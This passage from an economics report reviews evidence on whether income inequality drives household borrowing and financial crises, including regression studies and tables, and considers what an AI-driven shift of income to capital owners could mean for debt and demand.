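An earlier draft, *Does Greater Inequality Lead to More Household Borrowing?* (2016), describes the method. The data are credit records for millions of US households. These list every loan but not income, so Coibion and his co-authors used a separate survey to estimate each household's income from its debts and other characteristics. They then ranked households within their zip code, measured the gap between the top and bottom incomes there, and, starting in 2001, followed the households that did not move. They compared zip codes within the same county, so differences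 between states such as California and Ohio could not explain the result.

Poorer households took on more debt relative to their income than richer ones on average. But they took on less of it in unequal places than in equal ones. By 2007, living in a moderately more unequal zip code (one standard deviation) changed the growth of debt, relative to 2001 income, by these amounts:

| Household's rank in its zip code | Effect on debt growth, in points of income |
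|---|---|
| 80th percentile | about +9 |
| Median | about +1 |
| 20th percentile | about −7 |

The differences hardly changed when Coibion and his co-authors controlled for credit scores, earlier debts and local characteristics. Evidence from mortgages suggests that lenders caused them. In more unequal places, banks turned down poorer applicants more often and charged them higher rates. Lower demand for loans would not explain the additional refusals. Credit-card balances, which lenders control less once they have issued the card, barely differed between places.

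Coibion and colleagues suggest that banks use income to judge how reliable an applicant is, because they cannot observe reliability directly and reliable people tend to earn more. The further apart incomes are, the more strongly a low income suggests that an applicant is unreliable, so banks move their lending towards richer applicants.

This is serious evidence against the idea that inequality pushes the poor into debt, but it is less damaging to the two-group model than it first seems. The bottom group in that model is everyone outside the top 5 percent, which includes the household at the 80th percentile that borrowed more where inequality was higher. Also, because credit markets are national, the savings of rich New Yorkers could lower mortgage rates in every zip code in the country, and a study that compares one zip code with the next cannot detect that effect. The study also covers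 only the last few years of a rise in debt that began in the early 1980s.

Together, the studies suggest that income concentration probably made credit cheaper across the country, and that lenders lent more to middle- and upper-middle-income people than to the poor.

### Lenders, borrowers or governments

Economists disagree about what set off the borrowing. Kumhof and his co-authors attribute it to lenders, who had more money than they wanted to spend. Daron Acemoglu also points to lenders, but thinks that deregulation freed them to lend more and that inequality played little part.

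Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse found in *Trickle-Down Consumption* (2013) that when US inequality was higher, middle-class households saved less and more people filed for bankruptcy. Families may have been borrowing to keep up with what richer people around them bought, such as bigger houses and better schools.

Raghuram Rajan, a former chief economist of the IMF, argued in the 2010 book *Fault Lines* that politicians were responsible for the growth in household debt. Voters whose wages had stalled wanted help, but redistributive taxes were hard to get through Congress, and better education would take decades to have an effect. Governments therefore encouraged easy credit, especially for housing, which let families spend more even though they weren't earning more.

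| Who started it | What happened first | Expected effect on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Rich savers (Kumhof and colleagues) | Top earners saved more and looked for borrowers | Lower |
| Deregulated lenders (Acemoglu) | Banks became free to take more risk | Lower for risky borrowers |
| Households keeping up (Bertrand and Morse) | Families wanted to spend more than they earned | Higher |
| Politicians (Rajan) | Governments subsidised or guaranteed loans | Lower for favoured borrowers |

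Interest rates after inflation fell between the early 1980s and 2008, which suggests that household debt rose more because lenders offered more credit than because borrowers wanted more. But foreign savings also pushed rates down. Research that Kumhof and colleagues cite found that in US counties with many subprime mortgages, credit grew fastest where incomes grew slowest. Families with good prospects usually borrow more when their incomes are growing, so this also suggests that lenders or policy drove the borrowing. Coibion and colleagues found that banks refused more poor applicants in unequal places, which seems to contradict Rajan's argument that politicians responded to inequality by making credit easier to get. But federal housing policy applies everywhere, so a comparison between zip codes could miss its effect.

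People's expectations could also change the answer. Kumhof and colleagues ran a version of the model in which top earners have no special taste for wealth and half of any rise in inequality fades after 35 years. Debt grew about as much, because bottom earners expected to recover some of their lost income and borrowed in the meantime. It is hard to tell the two cases apart from US data, because nobody knows what households expected their incomes to be in 2030.

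Bianchi, Ceneri and colleagues (2026), in *Fiscal Policy and the Saving Glut of the Rich*, give a different policy explanation for the saving glut, based on how the government pays for redistribution. They argue that in the 1960s and 1970s the US government paid for part of its transfers through inflation, which reduced the real value of debts, including household debts. From the early 1980s it borrowed instead and relied on future taxes, which would fall mostly on high earners. High earners responded by building up claims on the government and on other households. They estimate that this shift contributed significantly to the saving glut. If so, some of the saving that seems to come from inequality came from how the government financed redistribution.

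### Household debt today

US households owed $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, a record in dollars, according to New York Fed figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026). Borrowers were behind on 5 percent of it. Mortgages make up about 70 percent of the total.

US household debt is much lower relative to income than it was before the 2008 crisis. It is about 60 percent of GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion a year, compared with 98 percent in 2007. It is also about 80 percent of households' after-tax income. These are rough calculations, and the 2007 figure comes from a different data series, but the gap is far too large to be explained by differences in measurement. Over the past year the debt grew by $520 billion, or 2.8 percent. Incomes before adjusting for inflation have grown faster than that in most recent years, so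 debt relative to income is probably flat or falling.

In the UK, household debt was roughly 120 percent of after-tax income in 2025, down from more than 150 percent in 2008. British households are more exposed to higher interest rates than that fall suggests, because their mortgage rates are usually fixed for only a few years. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Projects Higher Payments for 6.5 Million Owner-Occupier Mortgages* (2026) reports that about 7 million of the 9 million owner-occupier mortgages in the UK will come up for refinancing between June 2026 and the end of 2029. Payments are likely to rise on about 6.5 million of them, typically by around £100 a month, and by more than £500 on about 400,000.

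Both countries would therefore enter an AI transition with less household debt than they had in 2007. But national ratios don't show who owes the money, and a low average is not very reassuring if the debt is concentrated among people whose jobs AI replaces.

### Whether AI would start the process again

AI would repeat the pattern of 1983 to 2008 only if it permanently raised the income of the top group, those people saved a large part of it, and their savings reached households as loans. The latest income surveys do not yet show the first of these steps.

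Another problem for this theory is that the debt builds up slowly. In the model, a one-point rise in the top group's income share eventually adds more than 10 points to everyone else's debt ratio, but over several decades. If AI moved several points of income to its owners within five years, little of the resulting debt would exist by then. A fast transition would cause damage mainly because people who lost their jobs would default on loans they already had.

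The owners of AI can also lend their savings to companies and the government. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers, the large technology companies that build most data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. That is more than half the growth in US household debt over the past year. The federal government has also been borrowing well over $1 trillion a year. Investors who can buy government bonds or the bonds of very profitable companies have good reason to avoid the mortgages of office workers whose jobs AI may take.

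This competition may not last. If AI succeeds and companies finish most of their data centres, profits would stay high while the need for new investment fell. Interest rates would then tend to drop, and lenders would look for borrowers again. If AI disappoints, construction would also stop, but income would not shift permanently to the top, so the extra savings that drive this process would never appear.

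Mortgage rules are stricter than in 2007. Since 2014, US mortgage lenders have had to check that a borrower can afford the loan, and the Bank of England has limited mortgages of 4.5 times income or more to 15 percent of new lending. In 2025, British regulators loosened how they apply that limit to individual banks. These rules are based on income at the time of the loan, so they would stop a family from borrowing to make up for wages it has already lost, but not a well-paid analyst from taking out a large mortgage a year before AI made her redundant.

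Banks could also refuse to lend. In Coibion's explanation, they treat a high income as a sign of a safer borrower. That sign would become less reliable if AI threatened well-paid office work in particular, as Rockall and her co-authors' study of Britain suggests it could. Lenders who noticed would lend less to the high earners they now prefer, while the rest would go on giving the largest loans to people whose incomes had become less safe.

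Households can still borrow on their existing credit lines. US credit-card debt reached a record $1.29 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to New York Fed data reported by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Задолженность американцев по кредитным картам достигла рекордных $1,29 трлн* (2026). Home-equity credit lines, which let owners borrow against their houses, grew by $23 billion, the most since 2005, to $481 billion. Both are small compared with the $13.4 trillion of mortgages. But a worker who loses her job and expects to find a similar one soon would probably use these credit lines first. If the job never comes back, she will have borrowed against income she won't receive.

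The largest uncertainty is what governments would do. If AI lowered many people's wages, a government could pay them benefits by taxing the winners or borrowing from them. Borrowing would leave the debt with the state, as mostly happened after 2008. The government could also make it easier for people to borrow, as Rajan thinks American politicians did before the crisis. This adds little to the budget deficit at first and is popular with homeowners and banks, but it would leave the debt with the households whose incomes AI had made least certain.

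## Whether rising inequality has come before financial crises

Kumhof and his co-authors built their model of lenders and borrowers to fit the United States before 1929 and 2008. Other economists have looked for the same pattern in many more countries, sometimes using records that go back to 1870. Several studies find that crises were more likely after top incomes had risen, and others find no connection, but all of them rest on a small number of crises.

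Most of these studies track the share of income going to the top 1 percent, which would probably rise if AI succeeded and moved income from workers to owners. The newest one tracks the top 1 percent's share of wealth, which also rises during a boom in AI share prices, even if AI later disappoints.

### 1929 and 2008

In both American episodes that Kumhof compares, top incomes rose and household debt roughly doubled relative to national output. People suspected a link soon after the first crash. *Inequality, credit and financial crises* (Perugini, Hölscher and Collie, 2015) quotes Marriner Eccles, who ran the Federal Reserve from 1934 to 1948. Eccles compared the 1920s to a poker game in which a few players had won most of the chips. The others could keep playing only by borrowing, and the game ended when their credit ran out.

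Bordo and Meissner (2012), in *Does Inequality Lead to a Financial Crisis?*, doubt that inequality had much to do with the 1929 crash or the 2008 crisis. In a summary of their research, they argue that American households in the 1920s borrowed mainly to buy cars, washing machines and radios, because lenders had started offering new kinds of consumer credit. The 1920s housing boom ended in 1926, three years before the crash. They blame the housing boom before the 2008 crisis on very low interest rates and new kinds of mortgages, which let low-paid workers buy houses at unrealistic prices.

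Other countries fit the American pattern badly. Top income shares also rose a good deal in Canada and Australia after the early 1980s, but neither had a banking crisis in 2008. Germany and Switzerland did, largely because their banks had bought American mortgage securities, so domestic inequality can explain little of their crises.

### How the tests work

To go beyond individual cases, researchers build a panel, a table with one row for each country in each year. One column is 1 if a financial crisis started that year and 0 if not. Other columns contain the top income share and other factors that might matter, such as credit growth, house prices and interest rates. A regression then estimates how the chance of a crisis varies with inequality when those other factors stay the same.

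The usual choice is a logit regression, in which the chance of a crisis is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = a + b × I + c × C + …

Here I is inequality in earlier years, C is earlier credit growth, and the dots stand for the other controls. The formula keeps P between 0 and 1. The constant a usually differs by country, so the regression compares each country with its own past rather than with other countries. The coefficient b measures how strongly the risk rises with inequality. Some researchers instead use a linear regression, where b is the change in probability for a one-unit rise in I.

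Paul (2022), in *Historical Patterns of Inequality and Productivity around Financial Crises*, estimates b at 0.886, with inequality measured as the four-year change in the top 1 percent's income share. A rise of one standard deviation (roughly the size of a typical departure from the average) in this measure multiplies the odds of a crisis by e^0.886, or about 2.4. A crisis risk of 2.3 percent a year would rise to 5.4 percent.

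Paul reports a smaller effect from the same estimate, about 2 percentage points. The figure is smaller because the standard method uses the slope of the curve at the average, P × (1 − P) × b, and the curve gets steeper as the risk rises. Even 2 points is a lot compared with the average risk in Paul's data, about 4 percent a year, or one crisis every 25 years.

These estimates depend on very few events. Paul's list of crises, compiled by the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, covers 90 crises in 17 countries since 1870. Only 26 fall in years with the income data needed for Paul's main test. Crises also come in waves. Twelve of the 17 countries had a crisis that began between 1929 and 1931, and twelve had one that began in 2007 or 2008. If one country's failing banks bring down another's, the list counts one event as two crises, so there are fewer independent events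 than crises.

### Inequality and credit booms

Many researchers test only the first half of the theory, that inequality leads to more borrowing. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts the other half, that fast credit growth often ends in a crisis.

Bordo and Meissner compared the yearly growth of bank loans in 14 mostly rich countries from 1920 to 2008 with earlier changes in the top 1 percent's income share. After controlling for economic growth, interest rates, the money supply, investment and the trade balance, they found that changes in the top share had no significant effect on credit growth. Credit grew quickly when interest rates were low and the economy was expanding.

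Perugini and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using data on 18 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. For each additional percentage point of income going to the top 1 percent, credit was higher by 0.4 to 1.1 percent of GDP in the same year. They tested whether credit was higher when the top 1 percent's share was high, whereas Bordo and Meissner tested whether credit grew faster when that share was rising. Perugini and colleagues also counted loans from lenders other than banks and controlled for how far each country had deregulated its credit market.

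That understates the long-run effect, because more than four fifths of any extra credit in their model remains a year later. If the top share stayed one point higher, credit would eventually rise by very roughly 2 to 7 percent of GDP. Private credit in their sample averaged 87 percent of GDP, so a lasting five-point rise in the top share would matter. But the theory is about households, and their figures also include loans to companies.

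Correlations like these can't show which way the influence runs. *Structure of Income Inequality and Household Leverage* (Bazillier, Héricourt and Ligonnière, 2017) gets closer to a cause by using an instrumental variable, which is something that changes inequality and affects credit only through inequality. The instrument was the number of conventions a country had signed at the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards. Countries that sign more of them tend to protect workers better, which should narrow income gaps. If household credit is also lower in those countries, the difference should come from inequality rather than, say, a housing boom.

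A study of 44 countries between 1970 and 2012 found that more inequality led to more household debt relative to income. The effect came mainly from the middle classes and was largely confined to developed countries. A later version of the study, by Bazillier and colleagues, extends the data to 2017 and adds countries' endowments of factors of production as another instrument. It again finds that inequality raises household credit, especially when the middle class loses ground to the top.

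This is the best cross-country evidence for a causal effect on leverage. Its weak point is the assumption that labour conventions affect credit only through inequality. Governments that sign many of them may also regulate banks more strictly, which would hold down household debt whatever the level of inequality. The finding about the middle class agrees with what Coibion and his co-authors found in American credit records, where poor households in unequal places borrowed less and better-off households borrowed more.

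### Inequality and the crises themselves

In 2011 Anthony Atkinson and Salvatore Morelli made the first systematic attempt to link inequality directly to crises, comparing inequality before banking crises in 25 countries from 1911 to 2010. Inequality had risen before the American crises of 1929 and 2007, but they found no such pattern in the other countries. In *Inequality and Crises Revisited*, Morelli and Atkinson (2015) repeated the exercise with better data and also tested whether a high level of inequality matters even when it is no longer rising. They found no conclusive support for a link between crises and either rising or high inequality.

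Kirschenmann, Malinen and Nyberg (2016), in *The risk of financial crises*, did find a link. They started with many financial and economic variables for rich countries over more than a century and dropped the weakest step by step. Inequality predicted crises even after they accounted for loan growth. It also helped in every period they forecast using only earlier data, while the other predictors helped only in some. The Council on Economic Policies' *Financial Stability and Inequality* adds that inequality was the strongest predictor they tried, and that bank loans mattered much less once they included it.

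Paul's study covers 14 countries from 1888 to 2013 and improves on earlier income data by removing capital gains. The estimated effect of inequality shrinks from 2 points to just under 1 but remains significant after Paul controls for credit, interest rates, inflation, government debt, growth, and share and house prices. Rising top income shares do not predict ordinary recessions, which is some evidence that the result doesn't just reflect the end of any boom. The effect is not statistically significant for crises before the Second World War, and it is smaller but still present when Paul leaves out the Great Depression and 2008.

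Bellettini, Delbono and colleagues (2017), in *Income Inequality and Banking Crises*, studied the level of inequality in 33 countries from 1970 to 2011. A Gini index one standard deviation (almost 6 points) higher raised the yearly risk of a crisis by 3.8 percentage points. A top 1 percent income share one standard deviation (3 points) higher raised it by 2.2 percentage points. These effects are large, since the average risk in the samples was between 4 and 5 percent, and they were larger still in countries that were already very unequal. However, the tests rest on only 14 to 24 crises.

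In contrast, a much broader study by Guillermo Peña, an economist at the University of Zaragoza, found that the combination of credit growth and inequality was associated with a lower risk of banking crises across 212 economies between 1970 and 2017. Most of those economies are poor or middle-income, and credit growth in such places often means that people and firms are getting their first bank loans. The result is probably a poor guide to the United States or Britain, but it is a reason not to assume that the link between inequality and crises holds everywhere.

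### Newer tests, including wealth

Jakurti's *Wealth Inequality, Asset Price Bubbles and Financial Crises* (2025) is the most recent test, and it uses wealth instead of income. It combines wealth shares with the same crisis list for 18 countries. When growth in the top 1 percent's wealth share was one standard deviation higher, the risk of a crisis was 4.5 percentage points higher, or 3 to 8 points higher in other versions of the test. Credit growth raised the risk the next year, while growing wealth concentration raised it after about two years. Bubbles in house and share prices were also more likely after wealth had become more concentrated, though this depended on how the test defined a bubble.

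That estimate is for a very large increase in concentration. One standard deviation is growth of about 4.8 percent a year for five years. In the United States today, that would raise the top 1 percent's share of wealth from 32.5 percent to about 41 percent, a much faster rise than any in the Federal Reserve's figures since 1989.

The estimate is also fragile. Missing data reduce the sample to 12 countries and 17 crises, and 12 of those 17 are the 2008 crisis in different countries. The model has about 36 coefficients, enough to fit almost any set of crises, so its near-perfect sorting of crisis years from calm years is not strong evidence for the model. Earlier results were less clear-cut. Jakurti reports that Thomas Hauner found in 2020 that wealth concentration predicted crises only when a country's wealth was also large compared with its income. Paul tested wealth inequality in ten countries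 and found no significant link to crises.

Jakurti also describes a 2024 study of the United States by Isojärvi and Jerow, who compared inequality with the warning signs that the Federal Reserve monitors. When income inequality rose, so did household debt, share valuations, corporate bond debt and the short-term borrowing of non-bank financial firms, all relative to GDP. The study covers only one country and measures vulnerabilities rather than crises, but it suggests that household debt may not be the only way inequality could lead to a crisis.

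### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different lists of crises. Jordà and his co-authors date the collapse of American savings banks in the 1980s to 1984, while Bellettini and colleagues use a list that puts it in 1988. The tax reform of 1986 led many business owners to report profits on their personal tax returns, and the measured income share of the top 1 percent jumped. Measured inequality therefore rises sharply just before the crisis if it is dated to 1988, but not if it is dated to 1984. Overall, dates seem to matter less than this example suggests. Paul repeated the main test with four other lists and got much the same result, and leaving out the years around major tax changes made no difference either.

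Whether a test uses levels of inequality or changes in it matters more. Suppose the top 1 percent's share rises from 10 to 20 percent over twenty years, stays there for ten, and then a crisis comes. A test of changes over the previous four years would find nothing unusual, while a test of levels would show a very unequal country having a crisis. Levels are the better measure in theory, since debts build up for as long as the rich have extra income to lend. Malinen (2013) argues similarly on statistical grounds that inequality and credit move together over the long run, and that a test using only year-to-year changes removes the trend that connects them.

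But studies of inequality levels can mislead too. Two things that both rise for thirty years will look related even if neither affects the other, and the countries compared may differ in many other ways. Bellettini and colleagues could not give each country its own constant without losing at least a third of their data, so they gave one to each of six regions instead. When they also allowed for differences between decades, the effect of the Gini index disappeared in their basic model and became weak in the fuller one, though the effect of the top 1 percent's share generally held up. An earlier paper by Bellettini and Delbono, *Persistence of High Income Inequality and Banking Crises* (2013), reported that a large majority of crises between 1982 and 2008 followed persistently high inequality. That finding is weaker than it seems if most countries were persistently unequal by their own standards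 in those years.

The results also depend on the period and countries studied. The studies that begin in 1970 cover a time when top income shares, credit and financial deregulation all rose together in most rich countries, so their effects are hard to separate. Longer samples include more varied conditions but rely on patchier data. Jakurti reports that a 2019 study by Destek and Koksel found that rising inequality predicted credit booms in English-speaking countries but not in Scandinavia or continental Europe.

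Finally, the studies differ in what they control for. If inequality causes crises by increasing debt, a regression that holds credit fixed removes the effect it is meant to measure. Bordo and Meissner avoid this by testing inequality's effect on credit, but they would miss any way inequality causes crises that does not involve bank loans.

In Paul's regressions, controlling for credit hardly changes the coefficient on inequality, and the effect falls only from 2 to 1.5 points. If household borrowing were the whole explanation, the effect should have fallen much further. Paul argues that total credit doesn't show who owes it. For the same total, a more unequal country may have poorer borrowers with larger debts relative to their incomes. Bellettini and colleagues found that household credit predicted crises and company credit did not, which supports that reading. Alternatively, something else,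 such as an asset boom, may raise both top incomes and the risk of a crisis.

### Reverse causes and common causes

Credit booms can also raise inequality. Banks earn more when they lend more, their staff get larger bonuses, and the owners of shares and property get richer. Bordo and Meissner give examples in which credit grew first. In Japan in the 1980s, credit growth picked up before top income shares did, and credit stagnated when top income shares rose after 1995. Top income shares also rose after credit started to grow in Sweden in the 1980s and Australia in the late 1980s.

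Asset prices are a related problem. In many countries, tax records count profits from selling shares as income, so a stock market boom raises the measured income share of the rich even if nobody's pay has changed. Asset booms often come before crises, so inequality would seem to predict crises when asset prices were the real warning sign. Between 2002 and 2007, the income share of the top 1 percent in the United States rose about twice as much with capital gains as without them. Before Spain's crisis, the share there rose sharply with capital gains included and much less without them. Paul notes that none of the earlier studies removed these gains, which makes their results hard to interpret, whether they found a link or not. Paul's own result holds with the gains removed, which makes it more convincing.

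Politics could contribute to both rising inequality and financial crises. Acemoglu argues that politicians deregulated finance because rich voters and donors wanted them to, and that this raised incomes in finance and made the system riskier. Perugini and colleagues tested whether changes in deregulation helped to predict later inequality, and whether inequality helped to predict later deregulation or looser monetary policy. They found little evidence of any of these links. Such tests can detect only regular patterns over a few years, so they could easily miss a slow political process that worked differently in each country.

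Low interest rates can also raise both inequality and the risk of a crisis, because they lift share prices and encourage borrowing. Conditions after the Second World War affected both too. For about thirty years, most rich countries had almost no financial crises, while top income shares were low or falling. Those countries also had strict controls on banks, limits on moving money abroad and fast growth. Any of these could have prevented crises, and a regression on a handful of countries can't separate their effects with much confidence.

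No experiment has tested whether rising inequality causes financial crises. Paul says the results show that inequality predicts crises, not that it causes them. Bazillier and colleagues come closest to a causal claim, but it is about household credit rather than crises.

### What crises do to inequality

In Paul's data, top income shares tend to rise in the years before a crisis and fall when it begins. Bellettini and colleagues show the same pattern for the United States, where the top 1 percent's share doubled, on average, over the fifteen years before a crisis and then dropped. Top earners lose the most income at first because bonuses, profits and stock gains shrink faster than ordinary wages. Their share of wealth can still rise, as it did after the American housing crash.

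Without some correction, the years of low inequality that follow a crisis would count as calm years in the data, which would exaggerate the link between inequality and crises. Bellettini and colleagues therefore drop the five years after each crisis begins.

A financial crisis that followed a collapse in AI share prices would probably lower top incomes, as crises usually do. Top incomes might not fall in a crisis caused by AI's success, because AI would still be doing work that people used to do after the banks recovered.

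### How well the models predict crises

A model that finds a real link between inequality and crises may still be of little use for forecasting. A common measure of forecasting performance is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen crisis year than to a randomly chosen calm one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In Paul's tests, credit growth alone scores 0.76, the top 1 percent's share alone scores 0.78, and both together score 0.83. Each score is uncertain by about 0.05, so the difference between inequality and credit is too small to show which predicts crises better.

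In a sample of 1,000 country-years with 40 crises, a model with a score of 0.83 could typically predict 28 of the crises if it also raised false alarms in about 190 of the 960 calm years. Only about one alarm in eight would then come before a crisis. Bellettini and colleagues report that the best version of their models correctly classified 5 out of 20 crises and the worst classified none out of 15.

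Inequality may still be useful as a measure of background risk. If the annual chance of a crisis rose from 4 to 6 percent, crises would occur every 17 years on average instead of every 25, and the chance of at least one in a decade would rise from about a third to nearly a half. A regulator planning for the next ten years should take that increase seriously, but it wouldn't help an investor decide when to sell.

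### How far this carries to AI

One reason for caution is that AI could concentrate income faster than it was concentrated before past crises. The top 5 percent's share of income rose by an average of half a percentage point a year in the 25 years before 2008, and by about one point a year before 1929. Suppose, for illustration, that the top 5 percent receive 60 percent of the income that shifts from labour to capital and bear 25 percent of the lost wages. Each point off the labour share then adds about 0.35 points to their share of income. In the middle scenario of Korinek and his co-authors, the labour share falls by about a point a year, so the top 5 percent's share would rise more slowly than it did before 2008. In the extreme scenario it would rise by about 1.4 points a year, faster than in the 1920s. The historical studies therefore cover the milder outcomes reasonably well but hardly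 cover the extreme one.

Who loses income matters as much as how fast they lose it. None of the increases in inequality in these data came from machines taking over professional work. Before 2008, workers in the middle and at the bottom of the income distribution lost the most, while well-educated professionals kept their jobs and their access to credit. If AI lowered the pay of lawyers, accountants and programmers, the people with the largest mortgages could be among those losing income. The old coefficients are averages over crises in which that did not happen, so they could be far too low or too high for estimating the risk from AI.

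Paul found that slow productivity growth also predicts crises. When output per hour had grown one standard deviation more slowly than usual over four years, the yearly risk of a crisis was 1.3 percentage points higher. This link came mostly from weak long-run growth and was mostly present after the Second World War. In the United States before 2007, inequality was rising while productivity growth was slowing. If AI succeeded, both would rise, and Paul's results would imply more risk from inequality but less from productivity growth.

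That combination is not safe in itself, since productivity also grew quickly in the 1920s. Paul cites research by Dan Cao and Jean-Paul L'Huillier, who found that a technological revolution came before the Great Depression, the Japanese slump of the 1990s and the recession after 2008. Fast growth can reassure lenders for years before it falls short of their expectations. Paul also found that recessions were deeper when top income shares had risen unusually fast beforehand, whether or not there was a financial crisis.

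If AI falls short of expectations, most of this evidence does not apply, because income never shifts permanently to top earners. Only Jakurti's result on wealth fits a boom and bust in AI share prices, and it is the least reliable of the large effects.

Taken together, the tests make it more likely than not that sustained income concentration has been associated with somewhat higher crisis risk in rich countries since the 1970s. They are much weaker evidence that concentration caused the crises, and they provide almost no basis for quantifying the risk from AI.

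### The studies side by side

| Study | Countries and years | What it relates | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordo and Meissner | 14, 1920–2008 | Change in top 1% income share and loan growth | Linear regression | No significant effect |
| Perugini and colleagues | 18, 1970–2007 | Level of top 1% income share and credit | Linear regression, some with instruments | Credit higher by 0.4 to 1.1% of GDP in the same year, per point of top share |
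| Bazillier and colleagues | 44, 1970–2012 | Inequality and household debt | Instrumental variables | Positive, mainly through the middle classes |
| Morelli and Atkinson | 25, 1900–2012 | Level and growth of inequality and crises | Statistical comparison | No conclusive link |
| Kirschenmann and colleagues | 14, 1870–2008 | Change in top 1% income share and crises | Logit | Predicts crises beyond loan growth |
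| Bellettini and colleagues | 33, 1970–2011 | Level of inequality and crises | Logit, 14 to 24 crises | Yearly risk +3.8 points (Gini) or +2.2 points (top 1%) |
| Paul | 14, 1888–2013 | Four-year change in top 1% income share and crises | Logit, 26 crises | Yearly risk +2 points |
| Peña | 212, 1970–2017 | Inequality combined with credit growth, and crises | Panel regression with lagged values as instruments | Lower crisis risk |
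| Jakurti | 12, up to 100 years each | Growth of top 1% wealth share and crises | Logit, 17 crises | Yearly risk +4.5 points |

Each change in risk is for a one-standard-deviation rise in that study's own measure of inequality, so the changes are not directly comparable.

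## When spending falls short of what the economy can produce

If nobody borrows or invests the savings of the rich, companies cannot sell everything they can make, so they cut output and jobs. This is another danger that arises if AI succeeds. A boom in AI share prices has the opposite effect while it lasts, because shareholders spend more as they get richer.

### A shortfall of five

Suppose national income is 100 and the labour share is 60 percent. Workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners spend 40 percent of theirs, so consumption is 0.9 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 70. If AI lowers the labour share to 50 percent, consumption falls to 0.9 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 65. Each percentage point drop in the labour share lowers consumption by 0.5, because the two groups' spending rates differ by 0.5.

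Companies can still produce 100, but to sell it all they now need buyers other than households to take 35 instead of 30. If those buyers still take only 30, companies lay people off, those people spend less, and sales fall again. Output Y stops falling when Y = 0.65Y + 30, at about 86. By then workers' income has dropped from 60 to 43, and owners' income has risen only from 40 to 43. In practice, unemployment benefits, lower tax bills and cheaper credit would make the fall smaller.

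In the middle scenario of Korinek and his co-authors, the labour share falls by about one percentage point a year, which would open a gap between spending and what the economy can produce of only half a percent of income a year. In their extreme scenario, the gap would be about 2 percent a year.

### Who could fill the gap

Companies could invest the extra 5. That keeps people in work, but it also adds to what the economy can produce, while households still buy a smaller share of it. The new data centres and factories pay off only if someone buys their output, so each year of high investment makes companies more dependent on future sales. Companies that borrowed to invest would struggle to repay if those sales never came.

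A single country can sell its surplus output abroad, but the world as a whole cannot. When a country does this, its foreign customers have to spend more than they earn, and it ends up holding their debts, as German banks held American mortgage securities in 2008.

A government can borrow the savings and spend them, as the US government has since 2008, though that may leave it less able to fund a rescue later. Or workers can borrow the 5 from owners and keep spending as before until the interest payments grow too large.

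### How borrowing now weakens spending later

In *Indebted Demand*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2021) study what happens after households have borrowed to keep up spending. In their model, savers save a larger share of a permanent rise in income than borrowers do. Interest payments move income from borrowers to savers every year, so a large stock of debt lowers total spending for as long as it exists.

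In the example, workers could borrow enough each year to hold consumption at 70, paying 4 percent interest to owners.

| Year | Workers' debt at start of year | Interest | New borrowing needed | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 70 |
| 6 | 26 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 70 |
| 11 | 55 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 70 |
| 11, if lending stops | 55 | 2.2 | 0 | 63.9 |

The amount of borrowing needed grows because each unit of interest paid to owners cuts spending by another half unit. When lending stops, consumption falls to 63.9, below the 65 it would have been if nobody had ever borrowed.

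A central bank can respond by cutting interest rates. Cutting the rate from 4 to 2 percent halves the interest on 55 of debt and encourages workers to borrow more. If their debt then doubles to 110, they pay as much interest as before, and the central bank can't return to 4 percent without doubling their payments. Low rates therefore produce a boom followed by weaker spending. As debt builds up, the natural rate of interest falls, and the economy may reach what Mian and his co-authors call a debt trap, where even the lowest rate a central bank can set is too high to restore full employment. They argue that escaping it takes redistribution or policies that reduce the causes of high inequality.

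In the model of Kumhof and his co-authors, the interest rate returns to 4 percent in the long run and the danger is that borrowers default. In *Indebted Demand*, the economy suffers even if everyone keeps paying their debts, because high debt and low interest rates come to depend on each other.

American households owe far less relative to income than in 2007, so debt probably holds back their spending less now. AI would have to set off a new round of household borrowing before debt held back spending as much as it once did.

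### The BIS model and the demand bottleneck

Most economic models of AI estimate how much it could help an economy produce and assume that someone will buy the output. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul drops that assumption in a model that the BIS published in outline in June 2026.

The model is task-based and has two kinds of household, workers and owners of capital. Workers spend a larger share of any extra income than owners do. Firms pay to develop the next piece of automation only if they expect its profits to cover the cost, and new firms enter until no such opportunities are left.

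Weak spending can also discourage firms from automating. Suppose a firm could automate insurance claims for $100 million and expects profits of $25 million a year for five years, until a rival's product replaces its own. Ignoring interest, it would earn $125 million and go ahead. If it expects its customers' lost wages to cut those profits by a quarter, it would earn only about $94 million and drop the project, even though the technology works and there are tasks left to automate.

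Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's profit margins, product turnover and normal productivity growth at standard estimates, and matches the labour share and the natural rate to their values before AI. The four scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can take over and how much the reward for innovation depends on consumer spending.

| Scenario | Growth in output | Labour share | Natural rate (r-star) |
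|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual: human work still limits output | Stays at 2% a year | Falls less than in the bottleneck, if at all | Stays at its level before AI |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed margin | Falls less than in the bottleneck, if at all | Rises |
| Transformative AI: AI improves itself | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% | Falls more than in the first two, less than with transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its level before AI |

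The labour share falls furthest in the scenario with the fastest growth, so a loss of workers' income is not enough to stall the economy. With transformative AI, growth sustains itself, and investment no longer has to wait for workers to buy more. In the bottleneck scenario, innovation depends on sales to consumers, and automation reduces those sales by cutting workers' income. People who expect an AI boom and people who expect an AI slump disagree mainly about whether AI companies could grow mostly by selling to one another and to the rich.

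According to the BIS, the natural rate will depend on how far AI profits rely on consumers, how quickly competition cuts AI firms' margins, and how soon AI products and data centres become obsolete. Nobody can yet measure any of these well, and the BIS attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. Two of the scenarios may also be less likely than they look in the table. The BIS notes that no technology has permanently raised trend growth since the Industrial Revolution, and that tasks today seem to be complements, which would hold back explosive growth.

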